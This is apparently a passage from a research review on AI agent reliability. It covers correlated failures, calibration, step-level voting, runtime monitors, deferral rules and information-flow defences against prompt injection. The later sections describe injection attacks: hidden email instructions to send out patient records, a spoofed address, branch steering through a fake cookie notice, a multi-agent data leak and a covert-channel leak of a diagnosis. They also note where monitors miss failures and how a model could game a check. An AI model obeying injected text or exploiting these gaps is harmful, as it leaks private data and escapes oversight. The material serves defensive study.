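Lin and colleagues tested these ideas in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has to find and move objects within 50 steps. A built-in planner computes the agent's distance from its goal, and a step counts as correct if it doesn't increase that distance. With Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, the product of the average success rates for the first 20 steps was 49.0%, but the agent completed those steps without an error in 62.2% of runs. Over 50 steps, the figures were 13.9% and 27.4%. The errors clustered in the same runs, so the product, which assumes that errors are independent, underestimated how often the agent made none.

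At every step, the agent also estimated its chance of completing the whole task. Lin and colleagues compared these forecasts with what happened, for Qwen and for a weaker model from Meta:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 512 | 416 |
| Tasks completed | 51.4% | 31.7% |
| Average forecast minus success rate, steps 1–10 | −12 points | +30 points |
| Average forecast minus success rate, steps 41–50 | +42 points | +83 points |
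| How far into the run the first error came | 35% | 20% |
| Stated confidence in that step | 86% | 84% |
| Runs with an error that still succeeded | 10% | 8% |

Both agents' forecasts of success were far too high near the end of a run, when a warning would have been most useful. The number of steps taken so far predicted success better than either agent's forecasts, because failing runs tend to continue until the limit. Llama's forecasts were worse than guessing because they tended to be higher in runs that failed.

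A good average can hide this pattern. On 300 questions that required looking up several articles, Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts were 17 points too pessimistic at the first step and 32 points too optimistic at the sixth. Applying a single adjustment to all steps reduced the average calibration error from 12.5 points to 2.8 but left the late errors almost unchanged. A stronger model doesn't necessarily have better calibration. On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more correct answers than Qwen (71.7% compared with 65.7%), but its calibration error was about twice as large, at 24.8 points.

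Overconfidence in individual steps can matter more than dependence between them, because multiplying the steps' probabilities compounds the overconfidence. If an agent gives 95% confidence to each of 20 independent steps that succeed 90% of the time, it will estimate a 36% chance that all of them succeed, when the true chance is 12%. Lin and colleagues separated the two effects on chains of four school mathematics problems and found that compounded overconfidence accounted for about 47 points of the error and dependence for about 5.

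### Two copies of the same model

Clustered errors help an agent that must get every step right, but they make a second agent less useful as a check on the first. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how large this effect can be. The three independent researchers fixed their hypotheses and sample sizes before collecting data. They ran 18,000 small retail and banking tasks, called missions, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Two agents worked on each mission in turn, and ordinary code scored both.

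In 6,000 of the missions, both agents used the same model, Mistral Small 24B. The first failed on 39.4% of missions and the second on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. These joint failures made up 90.0% of the missions on which at least one agent failed.

This helps a process in which both agents must succeed. They both succeeded on 59.7% of missions, compared with 38.1% if they had been independent. But if a hospital relied on at least one of two such agents being right, both would fail on more than a third of missions, compared with about one in seven if they were independent. Butler and Finelli's objection to using majority votes among programs applies here too.

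Replacing the second agent's model reduced the overlap. With Ministral 8B, a smaller model from the same company, both agents failed on 73.6% of the missions where at least one failed. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, the figure was 79.5%. Ministral failed on half of all missions, often alone, which lowers the share of failures that the two agents have in common. Its lower percentage therefore doesn't make it the better partner.

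The odds ratio is a fairer comparison. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded, so it would be 1 if the failures were independent. The ratio was about 780 for two copies of the same model, 130 with Ministral and 107 with Gemma. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, so the study gives no evidence that a different company's model is a better check than a different model from the same company.

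Some of the overlap could arise because a mistake by the first agent spoils the second agent's input. But changing the model had a similar effect in two smaller experiments where the agents never saw each other's work. The replacement models also differed from the original in ability, so the study can't separate the effect of different blind spots from that of overall ability. Bhardwaj and colleagues decided to emphasise the odds ratio only after seeing the results, although the difference between using two copies of a model and using a different company's model also holds for the measure they had registered.

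### A certificate from joint measurements

The Fréchet bound uses only each agent's reliability. Bhardwaj and colleagues obtain a stronger guarantee by also measuring how often groups of agents succeed together. Suppose each of three agents succeeds on 60% of missions. The Fréchet lower bound on how often all three succeed is 1 − 3 × 40% = −20%, which guarantees nothing. Suppose tests also show that each pair succeeds together on 46.5% of missions. The missions on which the first and second agents succeed, and those on which the first and third succeed, all fall within the 60% on which the first succeeds. These two groups must overlap by at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33 percentage points, so all three agents succeed on at least 33% of missions.

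For more agents, a computer can find the lowest possible value by linear programming, a method for minimising a sum subject to linear constraints:

1. List all 2^m combinations of success and failure for m agents, and treat their probabilities as unknowns.
2. Put a confidence interval around each measured rate, for single agents, pairs and possibly triples.
3. Find the probabilities that fit all these intervals and make joint success as rare as possible.

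The resulting guarantee has a stated confidence. It assumes that the missions are independent draws from the same population, but nothing about how the agents' failures are related. For four agents and 717 missions, rates for single agents and pairs guaranteed joint success on at least 24.6% of missions. Adding the rates for triples raised this to 41.2%. The actual joint success rate was 53.3%.

A common alternative is to fit a model of the dependence, for example one based on bell curves. This can be worse than having no guarantee. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed a case with the same rates as the three-agent example, where the bell-curve model fits every individual and pairwise rate exactly but puts joint success at 39.2% instead of the true 33.0%. They then simulated test data and computed lower bounds that should hold 95% of the time. The fitted model's bound held in 36% of simulations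 with 250 missions and in only 1% with 2,000, because more data made the estimate more precise around the wrong number. The linear-programming bound held in every simulation.

If the hospital can run the whole process, it can count successes. On the same 717 missions, that would give a lower bound of about 50%, so the certificate is mainly useful when the agents have only worked together in smaller groups. The certificate also can't cover long tasks, since 50 agents or steps have about 10^15 combinations. It applies only to the kinds of missions and model versions tested.

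### Voting on every step

A developer can also try to correct errors before they spread, instead of bounding their effect. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models almost always failed beyond about six disks, which take 63 moves.

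The MAKER system makes a separate request to a language model for every move. Each request contains the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. MAKER repeats each request until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. This is a form of sequential test, which collects evidence until it is strong enough to decide.

To find the failure rate, suppose each vote is independently correct with probability p, and all the wrong votes, with probability q = 1 − p, go to the same wrong answer. That is the worst case for the correct answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k correct ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) · q^w. Now swap every correct vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and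 its probability is p^w · q^(w+k), which is (q/p)^k times as large. Since every winning sequence has exactly one such partner, the wrong answer's total chance of winning is also (q/p)^k times the correct answer's. The two chances add up to 1, so

P(wrong answer wins) = q^k / ( p^k + q^k )

If the model makes an error on one move in 1,000, its chance of completing the puzzle without voting is about 10^−456. Requiring a lead of two votes lowers the error rate per move to about one in a million and raises the chance of success to 35%. With a lead of three, the error rate is about one in a billion and the chance of success is 99.9%. Each further vote added to the lead would allow about 1,000 times as many moves, so the number of votes per move grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

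MAKER solved the puzzle without an error, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and a required lead of three votes. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can also solve it. They chose the puzzle to test whether a system of language models can follow a plan for a million steps.

### What voting needs

Voting works only if the steps are very small. If one request covered 500 moves, and each move had a 99% chance of being right, only about one answer in 150 would be completely correct. MAKER would then need a huge number of requests before the correct answer was three votes ahead. The answers also have to be easy to compare, as single moves are. Two letters to a patient can differ in every sentence and both be right.

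Someone must also know how to divide the task. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy themselves, and the position of the disks gives the model everything it needs to choose its next move. But a doctor investigating an unexplained fever doesn't have a list of steps in advance. Voting also can't correct wrong information from outside. If a laboratory mixes up two blood samples, every vote will be based on the wrong result.

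Most importantly, the model must not keep making the same error on a given step. The formula requires p to be above 50% at every step, not just on average. If the model votes for a particular wrong answer 60% of the time on one step, that answer wins 77% of the time when the required lead is three votes, and 98% of the time when it is ten. A single such step can ruin a million-step task.

In a trial on 10,000 random moves, GPT-4.1 mini was run twice and got no move wrong both times. At 95% confidence, this still allows for repeated errors on as many as about 300 of the million moves. In the full run, wrong answers did repeat more often than chance would explain, mostly when the response was long or badly formatted. MAKER therefore discarded responses longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. This removed many of the repeated errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

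The two copies of Mistral Small in the study by Bhardwaj and colleagues repeated each other's failures far more often, probably because of the kind of error they made. A model applying a simple rule to a row of disks can make a random mistake that it is unlikely to repeat on the next attempt, whereas a model that misunderstands a refund policy will probably misunderstand it every time. Many of a medical agent's errors may also be consistent misunderstandings, and voting would then select a wrong answer.

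### How reliable agents are in tests

Running an agent several times on the same task shows how much of its failure is due to chance. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues did this for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 research tasks involving web pages and files, and 26 airline customer service tasks.

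Suppose two agents each have an accuracy of 80%. The first always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the second has an independent 80% chance of success on every attempt at any task. If each agent tries every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 80% of tasks and the second does so on 33%. Voting could help the second agent if its answers are easy to compare, but it can't help the first.

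Rabanser and colleagues score this with outcome consistency, the average over tasks of

(2s − 1)²

where s is the share of attempts that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five attempts had the same result, 0.36 if one differed from the others and 0.04 if two did. Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest, even though the researchers set the models to pick the most likely token wherever the provider allowed it. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so.

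The researchers also made tools fail at random in a fifth of cases, and most agents handled this well. But many agents did worse when the same request was worded differently. Average confidence matched the success rate more closely in recent models than in older ones. On the research tasks, however, recent models were not clearly better at distinguishing their failed attempts from their successful ones. Over the 24 months, a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability rose slightly, while accuracy improved much more.

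Recent models also broke fewer rules in the airline tasks. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues left rule violations out of the combined score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1%. Another language model judged the violations, and it could have made mistakes.

The study covers only two sets of tasks and tests only one way of connecting the models to their tools for each set. Its scores are also measurements, not guarantees. If an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, the hospital can be 95% confident only that its success rate on that task is above 55%.

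## Monitors and deferral rules with bounded error, from 2025

A hospital that uses an AI agent can monitor each run as it happens and call a doctor when the run looks likely to fail. It can't identify those runs from a success rate measured in advance. The monitor usually relies on a second model, which reads the agent's actions so far and estimates after every step how likely the run is to succeed. Researchers call this model a verifier, although its scores are only estimates. Since 2025, they have developed rules that turn these scores into decisions with a proven limit on some kind of error.

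### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score drops below a cut-off, and a successful run has a 5% chance of scoring below it at any given step. If the steps were independent, a successful run of 20 steps would have a 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, chance of setting off an alarm. Over 100 steps, the chance would exceed 99%. Scores within one run usually resemble each other, which makes false alarms less likely than these figures suggest, but the hospital doesn't know by how much. It could divide the 5% among the steps, which by the union bound would keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole run to at most 5%. However, it would then need to know the maximum length of a run, and the cut-offs could become so low that the monitor catches few failures.

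*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) shows with an example that calibrated scores don't solve the problem. Out of 10,000 runs, the scoring model gives 9,900 a 0.5% chance of success and the other 100 a 50% chance, and both figures are exactly right. About 50 runs succeed in each group. If the hospital stops every run with less than a 1% chance, it stops about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

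### A fair bet against success

A better rule accumulates evidence from the scores over the run. This evidence can be pictured as the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, at every step, against the claim that the run will succeed. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, so her expected wealth after the next step always equals her current wealth. She can't borrow, so her wealth never drops below zero. An e-process is a running total that is never negative and never exceeds the wealth from such fair bets.

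Suppose the scoring model marks each step good or bad. Each mark is bad with probability 20% in a successful run and 60% in a failing run, independently of the other marks. Each mark multiplies the gambler's wealth by the mark's probability in failing runs divided by its probability in successful runs. A bad mark triples her wealth (60/20) and a good mark halves it (40/80). In a successful run, the expected multiplier is 20% × 3 + 80% × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. In a failing run, it is 2, and her wealth tends to grow.

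Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often she can get rich if the claim is true:

P( wealth ever reaches 1/α ) ≤ α

To see why, suppose she stops betting as soon as she has $20. Every bet is fair, so her expected final wealth is at most $1. It would be more than $1 if she had more than a 5% chance of reaching $20. For α = 0.05, the monitor therefore raises the alarm when the wealth reaches $20. At most 5% of successful runs then cause an alarm, however long they last and however often the hospital checks. In the example, three bad marks in a row bring the wealth to $27 and set off the alarm, and a failing run takes about nine steps on average to do so. The certificate for long stays in the clinic relied on the same inequality.

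### E-valuator

With real scores, nobody knows the two probabilities. E-valuator, which Sadhuka and colleagues first released in December 2025, estimates them from past runs whose outcomes are known. For each step, it trains a simple classifier to predict success from the scores so far, then converts the prediction into wealth. If 60% of all runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run only a 20% chance, the wealth is

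(80/20) × (60/40) = 6

Because this is an estimate, the bet may not be fair and the threshold of 1/α may allow too many false alarms. E-valuator therefore sets the threshold from a separate set of successful calibration runs. It records the highest wealth each run reached and sorts these maxima. A future successful run causes a false alarm exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold, so one number per run is enough, whatever the run's length. From the sorted maxima, E-valuator picks a threshold high enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ over possible calibration sets, at most a share α of future successful runs cause an alarm. This is a probably approximately correct guarantee, like the ones for learning a triage rule, and it assumes that successful runs are independent draws from one distribution.

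The threshold can be finite only if (1 − α)^n is at most δ, where n is the number of successful calibration runs. For α = δ = 0.05, n must be at least 59. With exactly 59 runs, the threshold is the highest of their maxima. With 58, the threshold is infinite, so the monitor never raises an alarm. With 200, the threshold can drop to the fifth-highest maximum, which catches more failures.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets, three of mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and three of general or medical questions (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). They used two tool-using agents, Aviary and OctoTools, and the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 4. The average false-alarm rate stayed within the limit on every dataset. These are the results on HotpotQA with a limit of 40%:

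| Rule | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm when the raw score drops below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Ville's threshold, with a random reduction at the last step | 41% | 84% |
| Calibrated threshold on the raw score | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

A hospital is unlikely to accept a 40% limit, and a stricter one catches fewer failures. Stopping runs also loses some correct answers. On MATH, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

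The guarantee limits alarms on successful runs but not missed failures, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 runs fail, and the monitor flags 5% of the successful runs and 40% of the failing ones. Of the 845 runs without an alarm, 180 (about one in five) still fail. The hospital can swap the roles of success and failure to limit missed failures instead, but then the guarantee no longer limits false alarms.

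### Whether the betting helps

An independent comparison found that a simpler monitor does about as well. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, calibrated one fixed cut-off for the raw score, using either conformal risk control or a stricter method whose guarantee holds with a stated confidence. On mathematics problems, E-valuator's calibrated version caught about as many wrong solutions as the cut-off set by the stricter method, but much later than the single cut-off, which raised its alarms about halfway through a solution. When Ville's threshold was applied to estimated wealth, the false-alarm rate exceeded the limit for one of the two models tested, at limits of 5% and 10%.

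The quality of the scores mattered more than the rule. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, monitors that used a model trained to grade mathematical steps caught over 90% of the wrong solutions by Mistral 7B, while those that used Mistral's own token probabilities caught about half. This may explain why the raw-score cut-off did so badly in the tests by Sadhuka and colleagues, whose scoring models were mostly weak.

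Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore learn the signal and the bet together in *Learn then Bet*. Their monitor consists of readable rules, such as "the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails", and it fires at a step if any rule applies. The learning procedure looks for rules that fire much more often in failing runs. In the version they tested, the share of steps so far on which the monitor had fired never rose above 68% in about 90% of the successful training runs, and never fell below 88% in 40% of the failing ones. (Both figures ignore the first 49 steps.) The gambler bets that the share is above 78%, halfway between 68% and 88%. Her wealth grows by 6.5% when the monitor fires and shrinks by 23% when it doesn't. The monitor stops the run when she has $100, which takes at least 73 steps.

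Chen and colleagues prove limits on both false interventions and missed failures. These limits require the hospital to have complete past runs labelled as successes or failures. New runs must be exchangeable with past runs of the same outcome, and leaving out one training run must not change the monitor's behaviour much. The limit on missed failures can be weak, and their settings allowed for 60% of failing runs to look harmless.

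In a test on a small coding agent that tried to fix software faults, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones, and it saved 34% of the tokens. The success rate rose from 18% across all runs to 22% among those the monitor let finish, but the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19. With so few successful runs, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 3% to 35%.

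### Acting or asking a person

A deferral rule decides whether to use a model's answer or pass the case to a person. A hospital using such a rule cares most about the error rate among the answers it uses, which a limit on false alarms doesn't control. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) bounds this rate at every moment in a stream of answers, not just in the long run.

The method tests 15 confidence cut-offs. For each one, an imaginary gambler bets against the claim that at least 5% of the answers passing it are wrong. With a moderate stake, each correct answer multiplies her wealth by 1.025 and each error multiplies it by 0.525, so her expected wealth stays constant if exactly 5% are wrong. If the allowed chance of failure, δ, is 5% and is shared among the cut-offs, her wealth must grow 600-fold before the hospital may use a cut-off. At this stake, that takes 260 correct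 answers if there are no errors. The hospital then releases answers using the most permissive cut-off that has met this requirement.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error rate among released answers stays below the limit plus a margin at every moment. The margin shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of answers released. Ignoring constants, it is about 22 percentage points after 100 answers and 2 after 10,000. The guarantee is therefore weak for the first few hundred answers, although Khosravi and Huo motivate the method with a hospital contract that an early cluster of errors would breach.

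In 480 replayed streams from eight benchmarks, the error rate never exceeded the limit itself. These are four of the results:

| Questions | Wrong without the rule | Limit | Answers released | Wrong among those released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 31.5% | 20% | 39.4% | 11.4% |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 23.9% | 20% | 63.5% | 15.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.0% | 5% | 71.7% | 2.6% |
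| CaseHOLD (law) | 34.0% | 25% | 49.8% | 20.3% |

The rule also stayed within its limits in 160 streams with deliberately unfavourable orderings, but in nine of the 16 settings it released nothing.

The method needs the result of an automatic check, such as a rule about drug doses, for every answer, including those it withholds. If the check can run before an answer is released, the hospital can withhold every answer that fails without the method. The method is therefore useful only when the result comes later, for instance from an overnight audit.

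Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, apply deferral to models that debate a question. After each round, the rule uses past debates with similar confidence and known answers to make a cautious estimate of how often the leading answer is right. It acts on that answer if the estimate is high enough, and passes the question to a person if this doesn't happen within four rounds. The rule handled up to 84% of questions without a person, with accuracy of up to 96% on those questions.

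Wang and colleagues limit the probability, across all questions, that the system acts and is wrong, which is weaker than limiting the share of its actions that are wrong. A 10% error budget could be split into 3% for an unlucky calibration set, 5% for ordinary errors and 2% for information lost in summarising the debate. If the system acts on a fifth of questions, up to 22% of those actions can be wrong. The proof assumes known limits on how much accuracy varies between similar debates and on how much the summary leaves out. Diagnostic tests can reveal violations of these assumptions but can't prove that they hold.

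### A single reliability figure

A buyer may want one number for a system that it can only query. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, asks the system each question about ten times and takes the most common answer. A person then checks that answer for 50 to 100 questions. The reliability level is

number of correct answers / (number of questions + 1)

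If 46 of 50 are correct, it is 46/51, or 90.2%. GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% on GSM8K. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano reached 89.8% on GSM8K and 66.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Mouzouni describes this level as a lower bound on how often the most common answer to a new question is right. Averaged over possible sets of questions, it is slightly below the true rate. However, the conformal theorem behind it requires a level fixed in advance, and this one is calculated from the results of the checks. If a system's true rate is 90%, about 43% of buyers who check 50 independent questions would calculate a level above 90%. After 46 correct answers out of 50, a buyer can claim with 95% confidence only that the true rate is at least about 83%.

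Mouzouni tested single questions and answers, not agents that take many steps. Asking a model the same question ten times is harmless, but a hospital can't let an agent book the same operation ten times to see which date it picks most often.

### When other agents influence the answer

Calibration can also fail when a model works with others. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated prediction sets, with a target coverage of 90%, for four small open models that answered multiple-choice questions alone. When the models were then shown fabricated messages in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell to 74%. For a system that averaged the four models' probabilities, coverage fell from 90% to 76% overall, and from 87% to 47% on a group of low-confidence questions.

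Under a common deferral rule, the system acts when the prediction set contains exactly one answer and defers to a person otherwise. Hu and Su looked at questions where the messages changed the averaged system's first choice from right to wrong. On 12% of them, the set contained only the wrong answer, so the system would have acted on it. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they tested, the share was 71%.

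Reweighting past cases, which can correct for a known change in the mix of patients, doesn't help here. The model now gives different scores to the same questions, but each question is as common as before, so every weight equals 1. Counting the messages as part of the question would make the weights depend on how often each conversation occurs, and anyone who controls the messages can change that frequency after the hospital has estimated it.

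Calibrating with the misleading messages present restored 90% coverage by making the sets larger. The system became reliable mainly by asking a person almost every time. It acted alone on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when it was calibrated and used without messages.

The messages were artificial and had little effect on some models. With its own threshold, Gemma 9B kept its 90% coverage, while Qwen2.5-7B fell to 61%. Coverage rose when the other agents were right or disagreed. But unanimous errors can occur without an attacker, since copies of one model often fail on the same cases. Hu and Su suggest testing how often unanimous wrong messages change a model's answers before choosing it for such a system.

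### When an agent's actions change later cases

A monitor can bias its own calibration data, because when it stops a run, nobody learns whether the run would have succeeded. Suppose the hospital recalibrates E-valuator every month using only the runs that finished. This leaves out the high-wealth runs that the monitor stopped but that would have succeeded, so the new threshold is too low. The monitor then stops more runs that would have succeeded, and the next threshold is even lower. The hospital can avoid this by letting a random sample of runs continue under a doctor's supervision, even if the monitor raises an alarm, and calibrating on those runs.

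The agent can also change the cases it handles later. E-valuator allows any dependence between the steps of one run, but not between runs. If the agent fills next week's appointments today, next week's successful runs may need more steps and look more like failures.

Conformal Selective Acting can handle some of this feedback because, like adaptive conformal inference, it doesn't require exchangeable cases. If the cut-off is unsafe, each bet only has to be fair or unfavourable to the gambler, given everything that has happened so far. Khosravi and Huo tested their method on models that they repeatedly fine-tuned on the models' own answers, using only those that had passed the check. In 100 tests, the error rate never exceeded its limit, which ranged from 15% to 40%, and the method released at least half of the answers. The tests reused five original streams and extended them with shuffled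 repeats, which removes some of the gradual change that such training causes.

The proof still assumes that the hospital fixes the confidence score before it sees the verdict, that more confident answers are not wrong more often than less confident ones, and that a cut-off that has passed stays safe. If a cut-off might become unsafe, the hospital has to restart the bets at intervals and wait about 100 to 400 rounds after each restart before it can release answers again.

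The limit also applies only to errors the check detects. A model trained on answers that pass a dosage rule may learn to satisfy the rule while giving bad advice in other ways, and its certified error rate would stay low.

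## Provable limits on what an agent may do, from 2025

A monitor may detect an agent's failure only after the agent has sent a patient's records to a stranger. Since 2025, researchers have developed guarantees that limit an agent's actions even if its model makes mistakes or follows an attacker's instructions. The researchers put ordinary code between the model and its tools, and prove which actions that code can let through. Shields computed from a world model also block actions, but they need probabilities for what happens next. The guarantees in this section mostly need only the user's request, a description of the tools and a policy.

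### An email with hidden instructions

Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's agent to read an email from Dr Lee's practice and send Mrs Shah's discharge letter to the practice. An attacker has added a line to the email telling the agent to send all of today's patient records to another address. The agent's model receives the request and the email as one stretch of text, so it may follow the added line. This kind of attack is called indirect prompt injection.

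Access control limits which programs may perform which actions on which data. It can't solve this problem alone, because the agent needs permission both to read email and to send records. The hospital also has to control how the email affects what the agent sends.

Information-flow control does this with labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether the data come from a trusted source, and the confidentiality label records who may read them. Combined data get the stricter labels, so a summary of the email and Mrs Shah's record is untrusted, and only people allowed to read both may read it. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy, for example that untrusted data must not influence the sending of records.

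The ideal guarantee is non-interference, which here means that untrusted data can't change which protected actions occur. If q is the doctor's request, u and u′ are any two versions of the email, and A is the resulting sequence of protected actions, then

A(q, u) = A(q, u′)

Formal versions of non-interference compare the probabilities of actions, because models choose words at random. Full non-interference would rule out some useful requests, such as "send the letter only if the email asks for it", so many systems guarantee something weaker.

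FIDES hides untrusted results from the main model and lets a separate model that has no tools answer limited questions about them. Costa and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with injected instructions. FIDES stopped every attack when it had suitable policies. Without policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against all the designs tested, including FIDES.

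### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL in 2025. It develops a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted text. It would handle the doctor's request as follows:

1. A planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the practice's address in it, fetches Mrs Shah's letter and sends the letter to that address.
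2. An interpreter runs the program. To find the address, it passes the email to a reading model that has no tools.
3. The interpreter stores the address in a variable, along with its source and its permitted readers. The planning model never sees it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that allows or denies the call, based on the tool, its inputs and their sources.

The attacker's line can't add a step, because the planning model finished the program before any model read the email. This property is called control-flow integrity. However, the attacker could write that the practice has a new address for letters. The reading model might return that address, and a correct plan would then send the letter to the wrong person.

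A policy can prevent this by requiring that the recipient of a patient record come from the doctor's request or the hospital's directory. The policy would also block a genuine new address, so the agent would fail to complete some legitimate tasks.

### What the protection costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of unprotected agents, but later tests found larger losses. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran five models on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent delegates tasks to specialised ones. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it, even with no policies set. The rate without CaMeL ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 36.1% for GPT-4.1.

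On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code for processing a tool's results before it has seen any. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) also report, in *The LLMbda Calculus*, that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completes.

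Small models have more trouble. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, compared five defences on 15 open models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. Each defence faced 13,935 attacks:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.66% | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.85% | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 3.12% | 40.1% | 60,500 |
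| DRIFT | 1.54% | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 0.14% | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0% | 28.1% | 17,100 |

With Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the agent's model writes the restrictions that the code enforces, so the model's mistakes can let attacks through. With CaMeL, a model's mistakes mostly cause tasks to fail. Granite-4.2-8B, for example, failed to produce a working program in 68% of runs. A low rate of successful attacks can also mean that an agent does very little. With DRIFT, no attacks succeeded on four of the models, but those models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks under attack.

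Xu and colleagues' CapLite uses fixed rules to derive its restrictions from the tool descriptions. The model must list every action that changes something, such as sending or paying, before it reads any tool result. Code then allows an action only if its recipient, amount, object and destination all appear in the user's request or the user confirms them. If the code is correct and the rules classify the tools correctly, injected text can't add such an action or redirect one. This guarantee follows from the design, so it doesn't depend on which attacks the researchers tried.

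CapLite has to ask the doctor to confirm the address it finds if she writes "her family doctor" without giving one. Nobody answered such questions in the tests, which accounts for 8–12% of the failures. Most of the other failures came from poor planning by the small models.

### What injected text can still change

CapLite doesn't restrict the text of a message, so a false dose in the attacker's email could end up in a letter to the right doctor. The guarantee also doesn't cover the agent's final answer to the user, so when Xu and colleagues calculated their attack rate, they excluded an AgentDojo attack that only tries to insert a sentence into that answer.

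Policies are harder to write for agents that operate a computer by viewing the screen and clicking. A policy can check for a command to send a record, but a click at a given position might log in, delete data or open a malicious website. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planning model prepare for many possible screens. The model's plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

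An attacker can still influence which branch of the plan the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The reading model mistook it for a real one, so the agent followed the plan's instructions for cookie notices and clicked on it. This doesn't violate control-flow integrity, because the click was part of the plan.

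Control-flow integrity can also fail when protected agents work together. Suppose a coordinating agent copies text from the email into its instructions to a mail agent. The mail agent's planning model treats those instructions as a trusted request, so the attacker's line can add a step to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, all using CaMeL. An instruction hidden in a database made them email job applicants' details to an outsider.

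They also proved that the problem is general. If agents can use one tool's result in a request to another tool or agent, then any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted source has some user request for which untrusted data affect an agent's plan. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions and passes it through a separate channel. None of the 4,745 attacks on it succeeded, and its completion rate on AssetOpsBench tasks was 3.2 points lower than ordinary CaMeL's.

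### Leaks through steps the program skips

Labels can also miss information that a program reveals by not doing something. Garby and colleagues found such a gap in CaMeL's tracking. A hospital version could work like this:

1. Set two flags, A and B, to true.
2. If Mrs Shah has HIV, set A to false.
3. If A is still true, set B to false.
4. If B is still true, email an outsider.

If she has HIV, A becomes false and gets a secret label. The program then skips step 3, so B stays true and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. If she doesn't have HIV, B becomes false and no email goes out. The outsider learns the diagnosis even though the final check reads only a public label. An honest plan is unlikely to contain these steps, but a guarantee has to cover every plan the model might write.

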